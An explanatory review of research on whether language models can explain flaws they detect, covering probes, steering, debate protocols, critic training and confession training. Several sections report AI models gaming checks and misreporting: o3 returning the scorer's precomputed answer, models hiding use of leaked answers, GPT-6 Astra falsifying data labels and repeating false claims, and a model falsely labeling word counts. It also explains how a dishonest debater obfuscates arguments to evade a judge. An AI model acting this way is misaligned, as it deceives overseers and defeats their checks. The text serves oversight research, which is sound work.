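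The same probes could not predict which errors would spoil the final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance level. Goel and colleagues see a dissociation between what the models encode and how they behave. However, the probe fired on 96–100% of the conversations with errors, and a signal that is strong in nearly all of them can't do much to separate harmful errors from harmless ones, whether or not the model uses it.

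The probes may also have detected something easier than wrong arithmetic. Goel and colleagues trained them on four types of error and tested them on the fifth, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91. The probes therefore had not merely learned what each type looks like, but a probe that relied on a cue shared by several types, such as an unusual number, would also score well on this test.

Most of the signal was already present after the first layer, which is a reason for suspicion because the model has had little chance to work through the arithmetic by then. In the logic study by Villuri and colleagues, by contrast, the probe stayed near chance through the fourth layer and improved gradually towards the middle of the network, as one would expect if the model were working out whether the conclusion followed.

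In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these, 144 described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged 45.1% of the hazards, while a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. They describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

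These two percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other is misleading. AUROC measures ranking, while the share of hazards flagged depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. For a simple yes-or-no output, the AUROC is the average of the share of hazards flagged and the share of harmless cases passed. The model passed 84.4% of harmless cases, so its output has an AUROC of

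$$\frac{0.451 + 0.844}{2} \approx 0.65$$

That still leaves a large gap, partly because the researchers' keyword search missed advice such as telling someone to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raised the share of hazards counted as flagged to 72.9%.

The probe may also have had an easy shortcut. A doctor wrote half of the cases for the study, and 132 of those 200 were hazards. The other half were real patient messages, of which only 12 were. A probe that recognized only who had written a case, and called every doctor-written one hazardous, would be right about 132 of the 144 hazards and 188 of the 256 harmless cases. That alone gives an AUROC of

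$$\frac{132/144 + 188/256}{2} \approx 0.83$$

Writing style is usually easy to detect, and the probe already scored above 0.95 in the earliest layers. Testing the probe separately on the doctor-written cases would show how much of the 98.2% reflects medical information.

### Corrections without comment

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied errors inside a model's own reasoning. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The researchers started the model's reasoning with the mistake 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued from there and concluded that Janet earns $20. It then used 3 + 4 = 7 in its final answer and gave $18, without mentioning the contradiction.

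Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output) silently corrected the mistake in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. But a Qwen model made open corrections in 43% of cases and silent ones in 20%.

The models might have memorized the answers to these well-known problems, or ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problems again. To test for memorization, Phan and colleagues rewrote the problems with new names and numbers. To test for re-solving, they hid the question when the model wrote its final answer, or made that answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". They also ended the reasoning immediately after the mistake. The table gives the percentage of silent corrections in each case.

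| Model | Original set-up | Rewritten problems | Question hidden | Answer refers to reasoning | Reasoning ends at mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 55 | 69 | 41 | 32 | 67 |
| R1-14B | 77 | 71 | 62 | 55 | 78 |
| R1-32B | 74 | 72 | 67 | 63 | 80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 49 | 12 | 12 | 81 |

The rewritten problems largely rule out memorization. It remains plausible that the model re-solves the problem, which could let it reach the right answer without detecting the mistake. Hiding the question doesn't prevent this, because the reasoning can repeat the question's contents. In the published example, the faulty reasoning includes all four numbers the model needs, so the model can add 3 and 4 again in its final answer. The last column also suggests re-solving. When the reasoning stopped at the mistake, Qwen's rate rose from 20% to 81%, as one would expect if a model that hasn't yet reached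 a wrong conclusion just works the problem out.

Silent corrections almost disappeared when the mistakes were the model's own, occurring in 1.9% of GSM8K problems for R1-8B and in under 1% for the other models. These figures are low partly because the models' own reasoning was usually right to begin with. When R1-8B's reasoning did go wrong, its final answer was right about 11% of the time, compared with well over half when the mistake was planted. Re-solving could explain this difference too, since a model that can add 3 and 4 will get the sum right on a second try, but one that has misunderstood a problem will probably misunderstand it again.

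When Phan and colleagues added the word "Wait" after the planted mistake, R1-32B's rate of silent corrections on GSM8K fell from 74% to 30%. They attribute the drop to the model correcting the mistake openly instead. In many of the silent cases, then, the model seems to have been able to put the correction into words.

### Changing the activations

None of these probe results shows that a model uses the information the probe finds. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which probes found features that the model did not use for its task.

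One way to test whether a model uses the signal a probe detects is to remove the error that set off the probe. Goel and colleagues had the model redo the step before the one where the probe fired, which replaced the planted error with a fresh answer. The probe then fired in only 32–39% of cases, but accuracy didn't improve. They infer that the signal is not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers. However, accuracy had little room to improve, because the standard models solved only 23–31% of the problems without a planted error, and the errors lowered this by 4 to 8 points.

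Steering is a more direct test because it changes the activations themselves. Phan and colleagues took the average activations from final answers that silently corrected a mistake and subtracted the average from ordinary correct answers. They call the difference, *v*, the critique vector. They then added a multiple of it to the activations in one layer while the model worked:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v$$

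With steering at α = 1, four models got about 2 points better at finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, if there was one. At α = −1, they got 1.5 to 4 points worse. Adding the vector for the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. In one case, R1-32B had accepted the claim that 9 + 20 is 30, but with steering it found the error and gave the sum as 29.

The critique vector affects how well a model finds errors, but the researchers add the same vector to every problem, so it can't contain the location of any particular mistake. The words most strongly associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "however", which suggests it makes the model more inclined to check its work. A model that checks more will find more errors, including some it hadn't represented before. Qwen also became somewhat more likely to reject correct solutions.

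Steering was less successful in the medical study. Basu and colleagues tried four methods, and the best one added the average difference between the activations for caught and missed hazards. It corrected 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed but lost 4 of the 65 it had caught. These counts cover only hazards, so a vector that made the model more likely to flag any case as a hazard could produce the same improvement.

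Another method steered the model by adjusting 20 internal features associated with hazards, but this changed none of its verdicts on hazards. The model may not use those features, or later layers may have compensated for the change. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use what a probe has found.

### From a label to a critique

Each of these probes outputs a single number, so even a near-perfect AUROC can support only the claim that a model represents *that* an answer is flawed. The argument from the discrimination–critique gap requires that the model represent *what* the flaw is.

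A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. Picking out the faulty step in an eight-step solution takes three bits, and explaining what is wrong with it takes more. Goel and colleagues suggest training probes to identify which step went wrong and what type of error it contains. They already have the labels for both because they planted the errors. If such a probe succeeded on new problems where the model's critiques misidentified the faulty step or named no step, that result would be much closer to evidence of an unstated critique than a correct yes-or-no label is.

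Hidden self-correction comes closer in one respect, because the missing content appears in the output. When the researchers planted 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning, the model wrote 3 + 4 = 7 in its answer, so it can produce the correct sum that a critique of the mistake would need. It is unknown whether the model ever compares the two sums.

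## Why a model may be unable to explain a flaw it detects

Saunders and colleagues wrote that models "cannot or do not" articulate some of their knowledge, and "cannot" could mean several things here. Better training would remove some of the obstacles to writing a critique, but others come from the flaw itself or from the people who have to check the critique.

### Knowing without a reason to give

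A verdict can rest on many weak signs. Suppose a summary has 20 small features, such as a vague phrase here and an odd emphasis there, and each is 1.3 times as common in flawed summaries as in sound ones. If the features are independent and half of all summaries are flawed, the odds that this one is flawed are

$$1.3^{20} \approx 190 \text{ to } 1$$

A judge that combined 20 statistics about an answer could be almost certain that the answer is flawed, but its full explanation would be a list of those statistics, and no labeler would accept any one of them as a flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) works from the hypothesis that we can know something in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step or by generalizing from data. A model that judges answers by generalizing may have no steps to report.

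Some flaws are diffuse. McAleese and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's code critics in 2024, point out that a real bug can span many lines of a program and be hard to pinpoint or explain, though they did not study such bugs.

Locating a flaw can also take far more computation than showing that one exists. For example, if *n* is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2 to the power *n* − 1 by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13. Those factors are easy to find by trial and error. For a 600-digit number, a refined version of the test still runs quickly, but no known method can factor many such numbers in a practical amount of time on existing computers.

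McAleese and colleagues may have found a milder version in competition programming. They sampled many solutions to hard problems, checked them with a test suite, and gave contractors pairs in which one program worked and the other didn't. Critiques from a model did not significantly help the contractors choose the working program. The researchers suspected that the critics had too little computation, since producing a working solution had taken many attempts and each critic had only one attempt.

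A model may also lack access to the process behind its verdict. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites as a human parallel, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can also misdescribe how they do a calculation. This obstacle is less serious for critiques, because a critic has to describe the answer rather than its own reasoning, and it can reread the answer to look for the flaw again. If it doesn't find the flaw, it will probably confabulate a critique.

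Finally, the reason may use concepts that its audience lacks. Barnes and Christiano argue that an expert can rightly be 90% confident in many more cases than they could justify to a layperson with an explicit argument of reasonable length. The expert's concepts make the argument short, and the expert may trust those concepts from long experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this in terms of computation. People could in principle follow anything a model does if someone broke it down far enough, but the number of steps might grow to, for example, the square of the original, turning a model's 10,000 steps into 100 million. In the 2022 experiment, a critique that labelers couldn't follow would probably have counted as invalid, even if the model had put the flaw into words well.

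### The obfuscated arguments problem

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI in which two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The judge can't check a long argument in full, so the debaters split it into subclaims, pick one to dispute, and repeat until the remaining claim is small enough to check. The honest debater should win by steering the dispute towards the faulty step, but only if it can find that step.

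Barnes and Christiano tested this with people as debaters and judges, on physics questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. (William Saunders, later the first author of the 2022 gap paper, built the web interface.) They discovered that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two huge primes:

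1. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that RSA-2048 has smaller factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable.
2. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so it has none at all.
3. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false. But a debater who could always tell which one, as the ranges got smaller and smaller, would be able to factor RSA-2048.
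4. The honest debater therefore has to guess, and the debate almost always ends on a range that really does contain no factor. The judge checks it and finds nothing wrong.
5. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, insisting that some step is wrong without knowing which.

In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which every step checked so far holds up, and an opponent who insists there is an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

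They also describe how to build such arguments. The dishonest debater keeps adding relevant subclaims that are probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024. The argument then almost certainly contains an error, but even the debater doesn't know where.

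A model in the honest debater's position would have a discrimination–critique gap even if it reported everything it knew, because it wouldn't know which step was wrong. Rewarding it for better critiques wouldn't help unless it also gained more computation or a better algorithm.

However, this obstacle only prevents the honest debater from criticizing a particular step. The debater can still object that the *conclusion* is false and cite the primality test, which is a good critique of the answer. Computationally demanding searches also seem unlikely to explain the gap on summarization, where people could evaluate an answer in minutes.

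### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover picks a subclaim and declares its probability too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues from there. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover receives

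$$a\,(t - p)$$

where *p* is the estimator's probability, *t* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and *a* is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds work similarly, but they check whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability it gave to the claim they support.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and declares 90% too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of

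$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

The dishonest prover does no better by declaring the probability too high. It gains nothing from obfuscation, even though the estimator never identifies the false subclaim. The estimator needs to judge with well-calibrated uncertainty, but it doesn't have to write a critique. The protocol can therefore supervise models that have a discrimination–critique gap without first closing it.

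The approach works only if the two models know roughly the same things. If the prover could tell which subclaim was false and the estimator couldn't, the prover could always pick a true one, say that 90% was too low, and collect 0.1. When a commenter raised such a case, Irving replied that the approach needs some guarantee that the estimator knows what the prover knows, for example because both are copies of one model.

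The protocol can also reject a true claim. An estimator can attack any argument by slightly lowering the probabilities of many subclaims, so an honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion changes little when those probabilities shift slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has a ρ of 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. The number of debates needed before training has a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds, so the protocol is poorly suited to long proofs. The researchers suggest having models write mathematical subclaims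 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debating the rest.

According to a July 2026 version of the paper, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the error.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes praised the technical work there but replied that it does not solve her original examples. Her problem was how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones when both are long and depend on every step. A protocol that rejects both kinds is safe but doesn't tell them apart. Barnes added that models may know things for which there is no argument people can understand.

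In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters this way, using questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve, and the smallest prover barely changed. In one printed debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supporting, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% every time, although it was given the passage. Guan and Hou describe the failures as "structural rather than artifacts of scale", which is hard to reconcile with the limitations they list, including small models and shallow debates. The experiment mostly shows that small models struggle with this kind of debate. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, and they do not regard the result as a refutation.

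### Can models describe their own computations?

Experiments on self-explanation suggest that models have some access to what drives their outputs. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) trained models to make choices by weighting the options' attributes in particular ways. The models could then report those weights accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, and some of the improvement carried over to choices they had not been fine-tuned to make.

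In one experiment in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", which changed its answer about half the time. They asked the model whether and how its answer would differ without the hint. Before any training in self-explanation, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, and its whole prediction was right in 8.9% of cases. After training, it got 83.4% right. A Llama model trained to make the same predictions about Qwen got 58.1% right.

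In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of", then asked how the output would change. The trained Qwen model was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for Qwen without the training.

So a model that almost never reports a cause of its answers can learn to do so, and it learns more easily about itself than about another model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that such results come from architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format, while a different model first has to learn to translate. Another of Li and colleagues' experiments, in which models described the features that Llama-3.1-8B uses internally, fits this objection. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, explained the features just as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. A much larger Llama model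 scored 63.9 out of 100, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers gave it a ready-made translation between the two models' formats. This dispute matters less for the discrimination–critique gap than for claims about introspection, because either way the information was in the model and training made it reportable.

However, Barez and colleagues cite a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predict another model's. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which models' stated judgments of grammar tracked their own sentence probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. It concludes that the evidence on privileged self-access is mixed.

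Training can also produce reports that are accurate for the wrong reason. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that plain fine-tuning on self-reports led to "causal bypass", in which a report does not depend on the internal signal it describes. Intervening on the signal during training reduced the problem. More hopefully, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models trained on a fixed set of explanations kept describing their own behavior accurately as it drifted away from those explanations. If the models had merely memorized the explanations, their descriptions would have become less accurate as their behavior changed.

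### What training did for CriticGPT

If models can learn to report more about themselves, they may also learn to report more flaws. OpenAI's 2024 code critic, CriticGPT, was an early test of this with now long outdated models. McAleese and colleagues estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT. Much of the ordinary model's apparent inability to catch bugs was therefore due to its training.

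The improvement came with a trade-off. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include an invented one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

Suppose one critique makes two comments and has a reward-model score of 2.0, while another makes five and scores 1.4. If each comment adds a bonus λ of 0.1, the short critique ranks higher, 2.2 to 1.9. If λ is 0.3, the long one does, 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. So how much a critic seems able to articulate depends partly on how many false alarms its developers will accept.

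Training can also make a critic less likely to mention flaws it might otherwise have named. Without the search over candidates, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT, although ChatGPT was also trained with more compute.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the invented flaws

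Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, exposed a related problem in a verifier for mathematical proofs. Their verifier writes an analysis that lists any issues in a proof, then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. In the first round of reinforcement learning, the reward was

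$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where *s′* is the verifier's score and *s* is the expert's. *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the response contains an analysis and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

This formula does not depend on whether the analysis is true. Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the expert scores it 0. A verifier can overlook the division, wrongly claim that the proof omits a case, and still earn the full reward of 1 because it also scored the proof 0. Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability.

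Their remedy was a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the issues in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Experts rated a set of analyses, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict those ratings. They then multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

An analysis in which every issue is invented should now get a rating of 0, and so no reward, even if its score is accurate. After training with the new reward, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

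The result shows that equally accurate verdicts can come with explanations of quite different quality. It is less clear how much the explanations improved, because the meta-verifier that graded them had also supplied the training reward. Some of the rise may reflect analyses that suited this grader. The rating also depends on the issues an analysis raises, so it may not show how many flaws the verifier failed to mention.

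Shao and colleagues found a similar weakness in the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}})$$

where *R*<sub>Y</sub> is the verifier's score for the proof, and the last two terms rate the model's assessment of its own work. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the model correctly scores it 0, and nothing if the model scores it 1. After training, the model typically identified the genuine issues in its proofs of problems it could not fully solve. Its earlier failure to do so was not a fixed limit.

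### Drawn out or taught

When a model writes better critiques after training, it may have learned to express what it already knew, or to find flaws it used to miss. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that the model had the knowledge all along. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier may also have just stopped adding invented issues to analyses that already named the real one, which would raise the quality rating even if the verifier described no new flaws.

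The improved verifier's score accuracy did not change, which is mild evidence that it gained no new mathematical skill, since learning to find more flaws should also have made its scores more accurate. But the researchers also trained it on the experts' ratings of analyses, which could have taught it something about what a sound objection looks like.

Seeing how few examples a model needs can help separate the explanations. A handful can show a model what kind of output someone wants, but can hardly teach it hundreds of kinds of error. Li and colleagues report that Llama reached 71–89% of its final performance at describing its own features with only 0.8% of the training data, though that was still 1,024 examples per layer, or around 32,000 in all. With the same examples, Qwen reached only 24–66% of its final performance at describing Llama's features, which was lower than Llama's, so the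 examples alone can't account for Llama's quick progress.

Another test is whether the gain carries over to kinds of flaw that were not in the training data. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on code, then ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When CriticGPT raised a problem and a contractor reviewed the answer with its help, the critique had found a serious problem in 24% of cases. A second contractor working without critiques rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers similarly poorly. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because contractors saw a critique only when CriticGPT had objected to something. Still, training on code is unlikely to have taught the model much about flaws in other subjects, so it probably had at least some of this ability before that training.

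A sharper experiment would first separate the types of flaw that the model detects but does not explain from the types it does not detect. Researchers would then train the model to write critiques of unrelated flaws. If training draws out knowledge the model already has, its critiques should improve only for the types it already detected. If training teaches a general skill at finding flaws, critiques of both groups should improve, and so should the model's verdicts on whether a flaw is present.

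A failed attempt to train a model to explain itself would be harder to interpret. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that faithful self-reports lagged far behind a model's performance on the decisions it was reporting, then appeared suddenly. Researchers who had stopped training before that point might have concluded that the model could not explain itself.

### Reasoning before the verdict

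Unlike the 2022 model, the DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier writes its analysis before its score, as most reasoning models now do in some form. The score can then draw on the analysis, so the two should match more closely.

Reasoning could close the gap in two ways. Suppose a model without reasoning catches 80 of 100 flawed answers and names a valid flaw in 60 of them. Reasoning may give it enough computation to find the flaws in the other 20, which raises the second figure to 80. Or the model may look for a specific flaw in those 20, fail to find one and decide that the answers are sound, which lowers the first figure to 60. In the second case, the model detects fewer flawed answers and explains no more of them than before, so a study of how reasoning affects the gap has to report both figures, not just the difference.

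A critique can be wrong even when the model writes it before giving a verdict. The DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier already wrote its critiques first when its analyses scored an average of 0.85. The judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* also explained their reasoning before choosing, and some of their correct choices still lacked the right reason.

Even when a judge writes its critique before its verdict, the verdict may not depend on the critique. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models used hints planted in the prompt but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A judge could likewise reject an answer because of its style but write a different, plausible objection. Researchers could test this by replacing the judge's analysis of a flawed answer with one that finds no problems, then letting the judge finish. If it still rejects the answer,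 its verdict depends on something that the original analysis may not have mentioned.

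## When a model could name a flaw and does not, and whether that is dishonest

In other cases, the model could have written the missing critique but did not. This is withholding, the "do not" in "cannot or do not articulate", and it can happen without the model deciding to hide anything.

The mildest reason a model may not mention a flaw it could name is that nobody asked. A model asked to translate a financial report, for example, may translate a table with a wrong total without pointing out the error. The task may also seem to call for something else. A model asked to write a speech in favor of a proposal has little reason to list the proposal's weaknesses. Training can also favor silence by rewarding agreeable or confident answers. DeepSeek's proof writer, which tended to call its own flawed proofs correct until its developers changed the reward, is probably an example. The most serious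 possibility is that the model is pursuing an aim, such as passing a test, that reporting the flaw would interfere with.

These explanations differ in what they predict when someone changes the question, the stakes or the reward:

| Reason for silence | A direct question about flaws | A warning that missed flaws do serious harm | A reward for reporting flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | The model names the flaw | Helps, because it implies a request | The model starts to volunteer flaws |
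| The task seemed to call for something else | The model names the flaw | Helps if it changes what the task seems to be | The model reports flaws in more kinds of task |
| Training rewarded agreeable or confident answers | Helps less if the question hints at the answer the user hopes for | Helps a little | Helps most, because it removes the cause |
| Silence serves an aim | The model may deny the flaw | Helps only if avoiding the harm outweighs the aim | Helps while reporting pays better than silence, but may teach better concealment |
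| Inability | No effect | No effect | No effect until training teaches something new |

A test based on these predictions needs controls. Suppose a model correctly rejects 40 flawed answers without naming a valid flaw in any of them, and a more direct request then produces valid critiques of 28. Some of those may come from having a second attempt. If repeating the original request would have produced 10, the new wording accounts for only 18. The new wording may also have led the model to search for flaws it hadn't found before, especially if it mentions where to look ("check the dates"). Researchers should also make the same request about sound answers, because the model might report flaws that don't exist.

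### A planted error in a courtroom

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made roughly this change to a request. They had eight models play the judge in 120 real US Supreme Court cases. Each model could open a correct record of the case and excerpts from both sides' arguments before writing the ruling. In one side's excerpts, the researchers had altered a procedural fact, usually the lower court's decision. A model could catch the error by comparing the excerpts with the record.

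The models repeated the false fact as true in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). But with a basic prompt, they pointed out the lawyer's error in 9%. Most of the remaining rulings either gave the true fact without mentioning the error or did not address the matter. Corrections rose to 25% with a second prompt that listed the judge's duties, such as evaluating arguments by their legal merit and the evidence in the record.

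The list of duties raised the share of errors that Claude Opus 5 corrected from 53% with the basic prompt to 84%. The share rose from 10% to 47% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 1% to 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the share Opus 5 left uncorrected fell from 47% to 16%, it was evidently able to name most of the errors it had passed over.

It may not have noticed them the first time. A judge can take the lower court's decision straight from the record and write a correct ruling without comparing the record with the lawyer's claims, and so without detecting any error. The models typically opened every file, but that doesn't show that they compared them. They may also have remembered these cases from their training data, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. So the list of duties may have prompted the models to check the lawyers' claims, rather than to report errors they had already caught.

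The models' reasoning could help settle this. A model that noted the discrepancy in its reasoning but left it out of the ruling had noticed the error and withheld it. To rule out memory, researchers could use invented cases, or alter the record to contradict what really happened. A judge that relied on memory would then give the real outcome instead of the one in the record.

GPT-5.6 Luna and the Qwen model did not respond to the list of duties. The models may have missed the errors, or the duties may have been too general, since they concern how to weigh arguments rather than whether to list false statements.

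The labels are somewhat uncertain because another model assigned most of them. When three people checked a sample, the majority agreed with the label for only 5 of the 15 rulings marked as repeating the error, so the true rate may be below 2.9%. Corrections still rose under the majority's labels and under those of two of the three annotators.

### Admissions under direct questioning

A question about a specific fault often works better than a general reminder. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, gives an early example. METR had asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote took the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned it. When METR asked whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

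However, o3 had openly described the shortcut in a code comment, leaving out only that the user would not have wanted it. In a sense this is the reverse of the discrimination–critique gap, because the model described the problem without giving the verdict. But when asked about some other tasks where it had gamed the test, o3 reliably judged its actions to be in line with the user's intentions. Direct questions can't draw out an admission if the model doesn't judge that it did anything wrong.

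Anthropic tested admissions more systematically in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report on the model's testing published with its release. The models had to solve problems using the company's internal data, in an environment where the answers could easily leak. Anthropic then looked only at attempts in which a model had seen a leaked answer. Most of the models never volunteered that there had been a leak unless they were told to in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages. Even with that instruction, Mythos 5 failed to report the leak in about a quarter of attempts. But when asked specifically about leaked information in a follow-up message, the Claude models admitted to having seen it in the vast majority of cases.

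This is better evidence of withholding than the courtroom test because Anthropic knew that the leaked answer had appeared in front of the model. The models could also describe what they had seen, since they did so when asked. In some cases, though, a model may simply have lost track of an early event by the time it wrote its final summary.

When the system prompt described using leaked information as "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention in its final explanation that it had used any. This result is harder to explain as a lapse, because the label doesn't make a leak more difficult to describe. The drop fits a model whose training has favored answers that look good, since the label makes an admission more embarrassing. The models rarely reasoned about hiding the leak, and the few examples Anthropic found were fairly harmless, such as working out how to "ignore" the leaked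 data.

Asking a model directly doesn't always get it to disclose a flaw it knows about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated false claims to a person or held back corrections. This fits the table's prediction for silence that serves an aim, although a few examples can't establish what the aim was.

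Apollo also tested a prompt explaining that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models. With this prompt, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. At the earlier rate there would have been about 34, so chance can't explain the difference. The warning reduced falsification but did not change whether Astra admitted to it afterwards. Apollo gave the low rates little weight as evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest.

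### Training a model to confess

If a model stays silent about a flaw because of how it is rewarded, a separate reward for honesty should lead it to name the flaw. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains the method. After answering a user, the model is then asked for a confession, in which it lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the original answer, so admitting a fault does not lower that reward.

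In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model notes that exact counts are hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then marks the sentences "(12)" and "(18)", so the letter appears to follow the rule. In the confession, the model reports that it did not comply and that its labels don't match the sentences.

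OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is apparently a share of all responses, not just of those with a violation, so its meaning depends on how often the model misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess to about 9% of violations if half the responses contained one, but 44% if only a tenth did. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives a more useful figure. When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 evaluations.

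*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) explains why a model might cheat in its answer but not in its confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. A model trained on the grader's reward will learn the trick. A false confession might also fool its grader 50% of the time, but an honest one only has to point to the trick in the code. If the grader accepts the honest confession more than half the time, the model gets more reward for confessing honestly.

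An experiment supports this. OpenAI trained a model on word-count tasks like the chef's letter, using a grader that was bad at counting to score both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader about the answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed to nearly 100% of its violations.

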